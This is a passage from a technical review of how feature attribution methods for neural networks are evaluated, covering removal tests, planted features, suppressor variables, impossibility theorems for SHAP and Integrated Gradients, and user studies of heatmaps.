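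In 62% of the transformer's cases, neither the ventricle nor the map's top region outside it made more difference than the control. The map's overlap with the ventricle in those cases was still 3.39 times chance, almost as high as when the model seemed to depend on the ventricle. In pairs of cases where the transformer depended on the ventricle in only one, the overlap identified that case 51.5% of the time, close to chance. For the convolutional network, the figure was 66.6%.

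Because the replacement pixels are random, the measured effect of removing a region is itself uncertain. Han and Kim ran two independent batches, A and B, of three replacements for each case and estimated reliability as

λ = Cov(A, B) / Var((A + B)/2)

Real differences between cases accounted for 90% to 98% of the variance in the pooled measurement, so random filling had little effect on which cases counted as dependent on the ventricle.

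High reliability doesn't show whether the intervention was the right one, which is a judgement about the task. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle only in the two frames that the expert had traced, the effect was no larger than for the control region. When they replaced it in all 32 frames, the effect was twice as large. Replacing it in every frame seems the better test because ejection fraction depends on the whole sequence.

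The two networks in this comparison differ in both attribution method and architecture, so the transformer's poor result could come from Chefer relevance, from a model that spreads its evidence widely, or from both.

Chefer relevance is related to LRP but is a different method. The basic LRP rule divides a sum among its terms, whereas attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which raises the same problem as the product x₁·x₂. AttnLRP, a 2024 method that Binder and colleagues cite, extends LRP to attention layers, and its paper reports higher faithfulness than earlier methods on several language models and a vision transformer. Binder and colleagues' experiments on Swin measured how fast averaged LRP maps converge, which is not evidence of whether the maps are faithful.

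### SHAP and the inner features of a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attributions to features inside a language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature stands for something a person can name.

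The language model was GPT-2 Small, and the texts were sentences from film reviews. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the autoencoder's features to tell positive sentences from negative ones, and computed SHAP values for the probe. They then raised each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

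The size of a feature's SHAP value had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of its effect for a linear probe and 0.279 for a small neural network. Integrated Gradients had a similar correlation for the neural network, 0.278. For direction, meaning whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful", the SHAP correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, neither statistically significant. The attribution methods agreed much better with each other, at 0.42 to 0.80, which is a good reason not to treat agreement between methods as evidence that any of them is faithful.

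The result is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, because the SHAP values explain the probe, while the effects were measured in GPT-2. If the probe relies on a feature that GPT-2 ignores, even a perfect explanation of the probe will fail this test.

The result for direction has a more specific problem. Each score is an average over 2,000 sentences, and for the linear probe it equals

wⱼ · (average activation in the 2,000 sentences − average activation in 100 background sentences)

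where wⱼ is the probe's weight for feature j. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference in brackets is only sampling error and its sign is close to a coin toss. With enough sentences in both sets, the averaged map would converge to zero for every feature. A correlation near zero is what one should expect here, however faithful SHAP is on single sentences. The probe's weights, which don't involve this subtraction, had a directional correlation of 0.410.

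The results for single sentences fit this reading. When each active feature was switched off to measure its effect, the directional correlation for the linear probe was 0.144 for a sentence's own SHAP values and −0.311 for the averaged ones. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. On importance, however, the averaged values did better for the neural network, at 0.371 against 0.077.

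### Maps built to score well

If the area under a curve defines faithfulness, one can optimise that area. Møller and colleagues did this with Ra-NEM, a second network that uses the classifier's internal activations to rank the pixels. During training, they keep a random number of top-ranked pixels, fill in the rest and reward the ranking if the class probability stays high.

Ra-NEM had the highest average score (insertion area minus deletion area) across four classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It scored 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, which masks random parts of the image, 0.374 for Integrated Gradients and 0.294 for the gradient. On one of the classifiers, VGG16, Ra-NEM ranked fifth.

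The scores varied considerably with what replaced the removed pixels. On the ConvNeXt classifier, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with black pixels and 0.261 with blurred ones. It beat RISE and Integrated Gradients with all three fillings tested, but it was trained with the same three, so this isn't independent confirmation. A network trained to maximise the score may also learn which pixels disrupt the classifier's output when removed, whether or not the classifier relies on them in the intact image. Ra-NEM shows that the curves can be optimised, which makes them less useful as the only test of such a method.

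Other researchers try to keep the inputs realistic while they compute the map. Integrated Gradients follows a straight path through darkened versions of the image. Several recent methods instead use a generative model to produce a curved path, so that the images along the way look more natural. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested whether the curve helps. They compared each curved path with a straight line between the same two endpoints, using three image datasets, two classifiers and nine measures.

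For one generative model, the straight line was significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. For the other, it was better in 10 and worse in 13, with no detectable difference in the remaining 25. Curved paths therefore brought no consistent gain. The choice of starting point did help. A straight line from random noise did about as well as the generative methods or better, without extra computation.

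The advantage of noise baselines over the usual black baseline may come partly from the test. The deletion and insertion tests replaced pixels with the dataset's average colour, which is close to mid-grey, and the noise baselines also average to mid-grey. Replacing pixels with grey favours a method that measures contributions relative to grey.

The same benchmark gives another example of the ranking of methods changing with the test. Guided Backpropagation beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients in the occlusion experiments by Binder, Weber and colleagues, which covered regions with blurred patches. In the benchmark's deletion test, which painted ranked pixels grey, it had the worst deletion area of the three on ResNet-50 and ImageNet, at 0.134 compared with 0.124 and 0.123 for the other two.

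### Whether averaging raises measured faithfulness

In the 2018 ROAR benchmark, SmoothGrad took much more computation than a single map but did not improve the result, and sometimes made it worse. Two variants did far better than both SmoothGrad and a random ranking: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies.

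SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad can all use the same noisy copies, but they converge to different maps. The average square equals the variance plus the square of the average, so SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give nearly the same score to a pixel whose slopes cancel, while SmoothGrad gives it a score near zero. The large difference in ROAR results between SmoothGrad and the other two is good evidence that the choice of expected map can matter more than reducing sampling error. It is less certain how much of the gain reflects real faithfulness, because blurring also improves ROAR results.

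Kavak and Wachinger's results are more favourable to averaging. They compared Integrated Gradients maps computed from one random noise baseline with the average of maps from 16 such baselines. As a control, they averaged over 16 random paths from a single baseline, which takes the same amount of computation. The table gives the means over six combinations of dataset and classifier.

| Measure | 1 baseline | 16 baselines | 16 paths, 1 baseline |
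|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| Insertion area | 0.347 | 0.458 | 0.417 |
| Correlation, random sets of pixels | 0.074 | 0.207 | 0.078 |
| Rank correlation, ordered groups | 0.245 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| Linear correlation, ordered groups | 0.373 | 0.550 | 0.408 |

Averaging over baselines improved all five measures. Averaging over paths improved the two areas but left the correlation for random sets almost unchanged, because the averaged maps still depend on one arbitrary noise image. The choice of what to average over therefore matters as much as the number of maps averaged.

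Less sampling error could explain the whole gain from 16 baselines. If each map is the expected map plus independent noise, averaging 16 maps can raise a correlation by a factor of at most √16 = 4. The correlation for random sets rose by a factor of 2.8, which is within that limit. Under this assumption, the noise in a single map has about 14 times the variance of the signal, and the correlation would level off near 0.28 with more baselines. These are rough estimates from two sample sizes.

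For infidelity, the levelling off can be calculated exactly. If the random changes are Gaussian noise of size σ, the map with the lowest infidelity is SmoothGrad's expected map, because minimising the squared error leads to the same covariance formula as the local linear fit. An average of m noisy gradients has an expected infidelity of

lowest infidelity + σ²·V/m

where V is the variance of a single noisy gradient, summed over the features. Take max(0, x) at x = −0.5 with σ = 1. The plain gradient is 0 and has an infidelity of 0.210. One noisy gradient has an expected infidelity of 0.328, which is worse. Three are enough to beat the plain gradient, 50 bring the figure down to 0.119, and no number of samples brings it below 0.114, because no straight line fits the kink. The noise level decides where this floor lies.

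Deletion and insertion areas have no such formula, but they depend only on the order of the scores. Once that order stops changing, more samples can't change the result for a fixed filling. Any gain from averaging must therefore end when the average settles. It remains open how soon this happens and how faithful the settled map is.

None of the studies above answers these questions for real networks. The 2018 benchmark compares averages with single maps, and Kavak and Wachinger compare one baseline with 16. Neither comparison shows how much of the gain comes from lower sampling error and how much from a better expected map, and neither covers SmoothLRP. One could separate the two effects by raising m until two independent averages nearly coincide, recording faithfulness at each step, and repeating the procedure at another noise level. Changes in faithfulness as m rises would come from sampling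 error, while the difference between the final values at the two noise levels would come from the choice of expected map.

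## Agreement with known answers: planted features and suppressor variables

The results of removal tests depend on what replaces the removed features, so some researchers use tasks where they know in advance which features matter. They either alter a real dataset so that a model can succeed only by using a feature they planted, or generate the data from a rule they wrote. Then they train a model and measure how much of the attribution falls on the right features.

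### Planting a feature in bird photographs

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained networks on images of pairs of similar bird species. Before training, they replaced the species labels with coin flips, so the bird in an image could not help predict its label. They then altered every image with a positive label in one of five ways: a watermark, blurring around the edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colours or a stripe of noisy pixels.

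The altered region was now essential for predicting the label. A network that ignored it would reach 95% accuracy on the 200 test images with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks and evaluated the maps of the 70 that exceeded 95% accuracy. They divided the sum of the absolute scores inside the region by the sum over the whole image, and expected a result close to 1.

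No method achieved this consistently. The best was a gradient-based version of SHAP, which put 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. A uniform map would have put 40% there. SmoothGrad (with 50 noisy copies per image), the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and LIME all did worse.

The maps were also poor at tracking how much a network relied on the altered region. This reliance has to grow as accuracy rises during training, but only SHAP on watermarked images showed a consistent increase. SHAP was better at finding large watermarks than small ones, although people are more likely to need help with the small ones. The maps often indicated the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even though absence is equally informative when only one class has watermarks.

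In a test on beer reviews, the planted feature was the article, with "the" in every positive review and "a" in every negative one. The classifier reached 97% accuracy. Some researchers read attention weights as attribution scores, but this classifier's weights gave the articles 8.6% of the total, close to their 7.9% share of the words. This counts against reading attention weights as scores for single words. It does not show that the classifier attended to the wrong information, because its attention acted on representations that already mixed each word with its neighbours.

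### Whether the model uses the planted feature

Without the coin flips, the model may not use the planted feature. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues paired dogs and birds with fixed backgrounds and assumed that a correct map would highlight the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it could reach high accuracy from either the animal or the background alone. A map that highlighted the animal might therefore have been correct.

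Some later benchmarks still assume that the model responds to the planted features. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), for example, places geometric shapes on crowded *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds unrelated to the class. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that answers derived from synthetic data can be trusted only with hand-built models, since a trained model may solve the task in another way.

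Even a hand-built model has undisputed attribution scores only where all reasonable definitions of importance agree, for example on a feature that the function ignores. Knowing that the function is x₁·x₂ + x₁ doesn't settle whether its scores at (2, 3) should be (8, 6) or (5, 3). Benchmark designers therefore have to choose a definition. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), for example, defines importance through interventions on the features.

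The coin flips guarantee that an accurate network uses the altered region, but it may also use other features. Suppose the class score is 10w + 3b, where w is 1 if the watermark is present and −1 if it is absent, and b is 1 or −1 depending on the bird's colour. The sign of the score always matches w, so accuracy is 100%. But the colour also affects the score, so a correct gradient map gives the watermark only 10/13, or 77%, of the attribution.

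Unaltered pixels can help the network. A dark centre might just be part of a dark photograph, so the network could detect dimming by comparing the centre with the edges. Zhou and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that features outside the altered region cannot contribute to the high accuracy. Some of the 31% of SHAP's attribution that fell outside the region may be correct, but the benchmark can't be used to determine how much.

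### Watermarks that score highly in every network

A high score on a planted feature is convincing only if the score is lower when the feature doesn't matter. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* by training 25 networks on each of three sets of cat and dog photographs. In the first set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had one, and in the third, none did.

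The measure of accuracy was AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog image a higher dog score than a random cat image. The networks in the first set reached 0.92 on similar test images but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes, so they relied on it. The networks in the second set stayed at about 0.89 on both kinds of test images.

Clark and colleagues then computed maps with five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of LRP, and divided the average absolute score in the watermark's area by the average over the image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been linked to the class during training explained at most 3%. The area scored highly even in networks trained without watermarked images, and the maps resembled the output of an edge detector.

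These maps may still be right about the networks, because the watermark did affect their outputs. When half of the test images had a watermark, the AUROC of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87. But the experiment is strong evidence that a bright watermark in a map doesn't show that the network learned to use it as a clue to the class. A well-known 2019 study inferred this when LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings and got similar highlights whether or not the watermark was informative.

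### A suppressor variable worked through

In the next example the model is known completely, its map is exact, and the map can still mislead. Let the target y be 1 or −1 with equal chance, and let n be independent noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model receives two inputs:

x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n

The sign of x₁ alone predicts y correctly 84% of the time. x₂ alone doesn't help predict y, since n is independent of y. But x₁ − x₂ = y, so the model f(x) = x₁ − x₂ is always right. x₂ is called a suppressor variable because the model uses it to cancel the noise in x₁, even though it has no statistical link to the target.

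The gradient of f is (1, −1) at every input, so SmoothGrad returns (1, −1) for any number of noisy copies and any noise level. The average converges after one sample, with no sampling error, yet half of the map's absolute attribution is on an input feature that contains no information about y by itself.

The map also does well on the other properties. It is the same for every input, and retraining to zero error doesn't change it, because every linear model that predicts y without error has the same weights. It would change if the weights did. Because f is linear, the map predicts the effect of every change to the input exactly, so its infidelity is zero. In a removal test that sets x₂ to 0, accuracy falls from 100% to 84%, which makes x₂ look important.

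Methods that multiply by the input can give the suppressor all the credit. For example, if y = 1 and n = −1, the input is (0, −1) and the output is 1.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, basic LRP | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values, interventional | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values, conditional | ½ | ½ |

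The conditional Shapley values differ because x₁ = 0 alone leaves both values of y equally likely, and so does x₂ = −1 alone. Only the two together determine y, so they share the credit. If we add noise to the input and average gradient times input, the averaged maps have sampling error, but they converge to (0, 1).

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example. A patient's blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Without the noise, a reading of 125 fits both a diabetic who ate nothing and a healthy person who ate 100 grams. A good model therefore lowers the probability of diabetes when breakfast was large, and the Shapley values for carbohydrates are negative. A reader could wrongly conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

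Averaging over many inputs does not remove a suppressor either. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated 8 × 8 pixel images in which the class affected the upper and lower left corners, and a random disturbance affected the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner was a suppressor because only the disturbance affected it. They trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets and averaged the absolute maps across 200 images each, expecting this to reduce the noise in single maps.

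Even when the classifiers were almost perfect, the averaged maps from LIME, SHAP and LRP gave substantial scores to the upper right corner. LRP scored it higher than the lower left, where the class signal was free of the disturbance. LIME's AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect pixels levelled off at about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The Pattern method, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, came close to 1. In the two-input example, it gives (1, 0).

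### The call for a definition of correctness

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that such failures persist because researchers design an attribution algorithm first and look for uses afterwards. If nobody has defined which features LIME should highlight, whatever LIME highlights becomes the definition of importance. They want researchers to find out what users need to know and state it as a formal problem before designing a method and testing it against known answers. They would improve robustness last, once a method is known to be correct.

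As a first requirement they propose the statistical association property. A method has this property if a feature gets a nonzero score only when it is statistically dependent on the target:

score of xⱼ ≠ 0 ⇒ xⱼ and y are dependent

Many popular methods can give a suppressor a nonzero score, including the gradient, LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change to the input that would change the output. Much of the evidence comes from *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), which derives the scores for a more general version of the two-input problem. The few methods that gave the suppressor zero, such as Pattern, all used the correlations in the data as well as the model. Ranking the features doesn't help, because a suppressor can have the larger weight. For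 example, if x₁ is the signal plus noise and x₂ records the same noise at half strength, the best model is x₁ − 2x₂.

One reply is that the map (1, −1) describes the model correctly, since the model does subtract x₂, and is wrong only if someone reads it as a claim about the world. An engineer who saw the map (1, 0) might disconnect the second sensor, and accuracy would fall to 84%. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of all the features a model uses.

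They answer that most users want something else. People use maps to check a model against expert knowledge, to discover what is related to a disease, or to decide what to change, and in each case they assume a highlighted feature is related to the target. A doctor who sees a high score for an irrelevant variable may reject a good model. In hiring, a model may use a protected attribute such as sex only to remove its effect from another feature. If the employer deleted the attribute because of its high score, the decisions could become less fair.

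They also question whether the model "uses" x₂ in the ordinary sense. In the data, x₁ rises with x₂, so the output stays at y whatever the noise is. Changing x₂ changes the output only if x₁ stays fixed, which never happens in this dataset.

The answer is a persuasive argument for stating the question, but it doesn't make the gradient incorrect. Sensors do fail one at a time, and then the model's response to x₂ matters. The claim about users is also partly an assumption. Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe it as what they believe people typically assume, and they support it largely with other researchers' descriptions of how their own methods can be used. It is probably best to report both that the model subtracts x₂ and that x₂ alone does not predict y.

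The proposed requirement is also too strict for features that matter only in combination. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are fair coin flips and y is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Each flip is independent of y, so both would have to score zero, although together they determine y. Martin and Haufe make the same objection to scoring features one at a time. Their example, the product of two variables that are 0 or 1, doesn't quite work, because the product is more likely to be 1 when either factor is 1.

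Their alternative, cc-Shapley, keeps the Shapley formula but treats the other features as if someone had set their values by intervention. If someone sets the glucose reading to 125, it contains no information about diabetes or breakfast, so carbohydrates get a score of zero. Using the method requires knowing which variables cause which. Its definition includes the target and the features but no trained model, so the scores describe diabetes rather than a particular network.

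### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend Pattern to single predictions of nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear function w·x to the model around the input, as LIME does. It then takes training examples, gives more weight to those near the input, and computes for each feature

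aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, w·x) / (Var(w·x) + λ)

where λ limits the size of the scores. Because the formula uses the fitted function's output and not the true label, the scores still describe the model. In the two-input example, with λ = 0 and equal weight on all examples, PatternLocal gives (1, 0).

The result depends on the neighbourhood's width. If y is also normally distributed with variance 1, and the weights fall off as a Gaussian of width h, the suppressor's score is −1/(h² + 1) times the score of x₁. This ratio is −0.1 for h = 3 and −0.5 for h = 1, and it approaches −1, as in the gradient, when h shrinks to zero. Gjølbye and colleagues prove that the suppressor's score is exactly zero in a three-feature example, but their proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset instead of the neighbourhood's. The proof therefore seems to hold only for wide neighbourhoods, though the score was almost zero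 in their simulation.

PatternLocal was tested on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 64 × 64 images in which block shapes on a noisy background determine the class. Each map was scored by the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the attribution would have to move to match the correct pixels. PatternLocal was clearly best when the class depended on a combination of two shapes. It was also best when the shapes moved and rotated, unless the background noise was spatially correlated, in which case simple edge detectors did as well or better.

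These results may overstate how well the methods would work on a real dataset, where there is no known answer to tune against. Gjølbye and colleagues chose each method's settings by minimising the distance to the known answer on separate validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and the plain gradient had none.

The second benchmark used brain scans with artificial lesions, and the network had to tell regular lesions from irregular ones. The table gives both the share of attribution that fell on the lesions and the earth mover's distance, for which lower is better. The "top scores" columns include only scores above 0.9 on maps scaled to run from −1 to 1.

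| Method | Share, all scores | Share, top scores | Distance, all scores | Distance, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 3.1% | 17.3% | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 2.9% | 2.4% | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Gradient | 6.7% | 19.6% | 0.124 | 0.171 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.6% | 46.2% | 0.101 | 0.166 |

With all scores included, PatternLocal barely improved on LIME and did worse than both gradient methods and even an edge detector. One reason is that PatternLocal and LIME scored whole patches here, which also contain healthy tissue. With only the top scores included, PatternLocal had the lowest distance of all nine methods tested. Integrated Gradients still had a much larger share on the lesions, but that share varied widely from scan to scan.

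The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks is too strong for the brain scans. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that PatternLocal makes LIME's highest scores more reliable when enough similar, well-aligned training images are available.

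## What a user may conclude about a model from its map

Tasks with known answers test whether a map finds the right features. But users often want to predict what the model would do with a different input. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would raise the model's score, and an auditor may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on how well SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods can answer such questions.

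### Reading a map as a hypothesis test

The theorem concerns a model's behaviour near one input when one feature varies by at most δ in either direction. The user considers two descriptions of that behaviour, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. A test is any rule that uses the map to set the probability of answering "falls". One such test is to answer "falls" whenever the feature's score is negative.

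Bilodeau and colleagues judge a test by its worst cases. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering "falls" among all the models whose output falls, and its specificity is the lowest probability of answering "rises" among all those whose output rises. Someone who ignores the map and answers "falls" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which sum to one. The theorem states that no test based on the map can have a higher sum, under three conditions:

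- The attribution method is complete (its scores sum to the output's difference from the baseline) and linear: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and the interventional version of SHAP have both properties.
- The class of possible models is rich. It has to include models that show either behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear further away, as ReLU networks of moderate size can be.
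- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the neighbourhood. A black image usually meets this condition.

### Two models with the same map

Suppose two models each have one feature, x. The input is x = 3, the baseline is 0 and δ is 1. Model A equals 0.5x up to x = 2 and x − 1 after that. Model B equals 1.5x up to x = 2 and 5 − x after that.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Output at 3 | Output at 4 | Attribution at 3 |
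|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With a single feature, every complete method attributes to it the output at 3 minus the output at 0, which is 2 for both models. But near x = 3, the output of A rises and the output of B falls. Because the maps are the same, any test based on the map returns "falls" with the same probability p for both models. Its sensitivity is at most p because of model B, and its specificity is at most 1 − p because of model A.

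The general proof builds such a pair for any two behaviours. It keeps the chosen behaviour near the input and adjusts the slope further away until the average output on the baseline produces the desired score. So no test based only on such a map is guaranteed to beat random guessing across all models in the class. This does not show that the maps of trained networks are uninformative, or that users will be wrong half the time.

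The proof uses exact maps. Sampling more subsets for SHAP, or more random baselines for Integrated Gradients, only brings the estimates closer to two identical maps, so a convergence guarantee doesn't help tell the models apart. The proof also doesn't involve retraining, unlike the theorem by Caraker and colleagues about rankings of correlated features.

The theorem does not cover the gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME or LRP, which are not complete in general. The gradient at x = 3 is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, so a user can answer the question from the gradient alone. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient detects whether a model responds to a feature if the neighbourhood is small enough, while complete and linear methods can fail in arbitrarily small neighbourhoods. How small the neighbourhood must be for the gradient to work depends on the model. The functions 0 and K·x² both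 have slope 0 at x = 0, but in a neighbourhood of any fixed width the second can change by any amount if K is large enough. The published proposition fixes one width for the whole class of models, which makes it too strong.

### How often the sign misleads

A worst case could be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an error rate for the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x. Take n = 2, x = 1 and a baseline distribution with mean 0 and mean square 0.6. The output is a − 1 and the average output on the baseline is 0.6a, so the attribution is

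(a − 1) − 0.6a = 0.4a − 1

The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1. For a = 1, the attribution is −0.6 and the slope is 1, so the feature has a negative score even though increasing the feature increases the output. The attribution and the slope have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, this happens about 30% of the time.

Someone who read the sign of the attribution would be right for 69.8% of these models, an error rate of about 30%. Someone who always answered "falls" would be right almost as often, because the slope is negative for 69.1% of them.

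In this family, a user who knows the formula can set the attribution equal to 0.4a − 1, solve for a, and compute the slope exactly. The mistake is to read the sign of the attribution as the sign of the slope. In a rich class of models, a user cannot calculate the slope from the attribution, because many different functions can produce the same attribution.

### Trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether training makes maps more informative than the theorem guarantees. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and wine origin, and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset with different random seeds and explained 20 test examples per network. For each feature they tested, they made 20 copies of the example and shifted that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

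They set two tasks. In the recourse task, the map had to show whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it. In the spurious-feature task, it had to show whether the output varied with the feature more than in 80% of comparison cases. They tried 40 thresholds on the score for each task.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but were also close to chance on images. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with each feature's minimum.

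The tabular results are more convincing than the image results. Even the plain gradient failed on images, which is surprising because a slope should usually predict what happens when one pixel changes by a tenth of its range. Numerical problems may have contributed, since smaller changes sometimes left the networks' outputs unchanged. The image tasks also tested ten single pixels per image, while people usually read whole regions of a heatmap.

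### Objections to the theorem

Knowledge about a model can make some maps conclusive, even if no test is guaranteed to work for every model. Suppose we know that the slope is always between −1 and 1, and that near x = 3 it is either 1 or −1. With the baseline at 0, the attribution can be between −1 and 3 if the output rises near x = 3, and between −3 and 1 if it falls there. An attribution of 2 therefore proves that the output rises. The theorem's conclusion still holds for this class of models, because attributions between −1 and 1 fit both behaviours.

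One can also object that the task tests something the methods don't measure. SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare an input with a baseline, and for models A and B they correctly show that going from 0 to 3 raises the output by 2. Bilodeau and colleagues ask about small moves around 3. This objection is a fair defence of the methods but not of how people use them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

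The theorem is stated for continuous features, so it does not directly cover rules that are either in force or not, but the same reading can fail for them too. Suppose the output is 1 if exactly one of two rules is in force and 0 otherwise. If both are in force and the baseline has neither, each rule contributes 1 when it is added first and −1 when it is added second. Both Shapley values are therefore zero, even though dropping either rule changes the output from 0 to 1.

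### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model on inputs chosen to answer it. In the one-feature example, one more evaluation of each model, at x = 4, gives 3 for model A and 1 for model B.

They also calculate how many evaluations a guarantee requires. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of input, and the user wants to know whether changes of up to δ in some features can move it by ε. For one feature, they give the probability that n random evaluations detect such an effect as

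1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With several features, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is raised to the power of the number of features. For ten features, with L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 evaluations give a probability above 90%.

That figure seems too low for the worst case. The formula assumes that the region where the output visibly changes lies entirely inside the search range. If the effect is largest at a corner of that range, the region is only half as wide in each feature, and random search needs about 22 million evaluations. A grid of three evenly spaced values per feature always detects the effect, and needs only 3 evaluations for one feature and 59,049 for ten.

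The number of evaluations still grows exponentially with the number of features, and it depends on a limit L that users of real networks seldom know. With L = 10, the grid needs 26 values per feature, or about 1.4 · 10¹⁴ evaluations for ten features. A narrower question can require far fewer. For example, an auditor needs only two evaluations to learn whether replacing a whole watermark with the surrounding colour changes the output. As in the removal tests, the answer may not hold for other replacements.

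### What people learn from heatmaps

Researchers have often drawn conclusions from maps without testing them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing networks from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three came with further experiments. In the game Breakout, high scores on a gap in the brick wall seemed to show that a network had learned to aim at gaps, but when Atrey and colleagues moved the gap, the high scores did not reliably move with it. They recommended using maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

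Later studies measured what people can predict after seeing maps. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, divided 180 people without training in machine learning into nine groups. One group saw only a bird classifier's predictions, and each of the others also saw one type of explanation. The participants then predicted which images the classifier would get right.

The groups given maps from LRP, SmoothGrad, LIME, Grad-CAM or its predecessor CAM did not differ significantly from the group given no explanations. Two other types of explanation worked significantly better than the maps. One showed how much concepts such as stripes mattered, and the other showed what change to the image would have led to a different prediction. With about 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from maps, so it is weaker evidence that maps do not help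 at all than that the other explanations helped more.

Some of a map's effect may come simply from giving people something extra to look at. To test this, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) included a control group that saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without the classifier. It reports that these maps made people worse at predicting the classifier than having no map. A plausible but irrelevant heatmap can do harm, which is a reason to check that maps depend on the model before showing them to users.

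### Correct maps and the people who read them

In most user studies, no one knows whether the maps are correct, so a poor result could come from either the map or the reader. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by simulating the classifier. Each of their 200 participants saw curves of 200 time points, with random ups and downs plus one peak or valley 30 points wide. A peak meant class A and a valley class B. A heatmap marked where the peak or valley was, but not which it was.

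The participants were randomly assigned to four groups, whose heatmaps overlapped with the true location by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without it, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the true location | Mean accuracy | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
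| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

A shift of only 9 time points, which reduced the overlap to 70%, brought the average close to chance. The further drop to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. A small improvement in a faithfulness score may therefore matter a lot to users or not at all, depending on where it falls on the scale.

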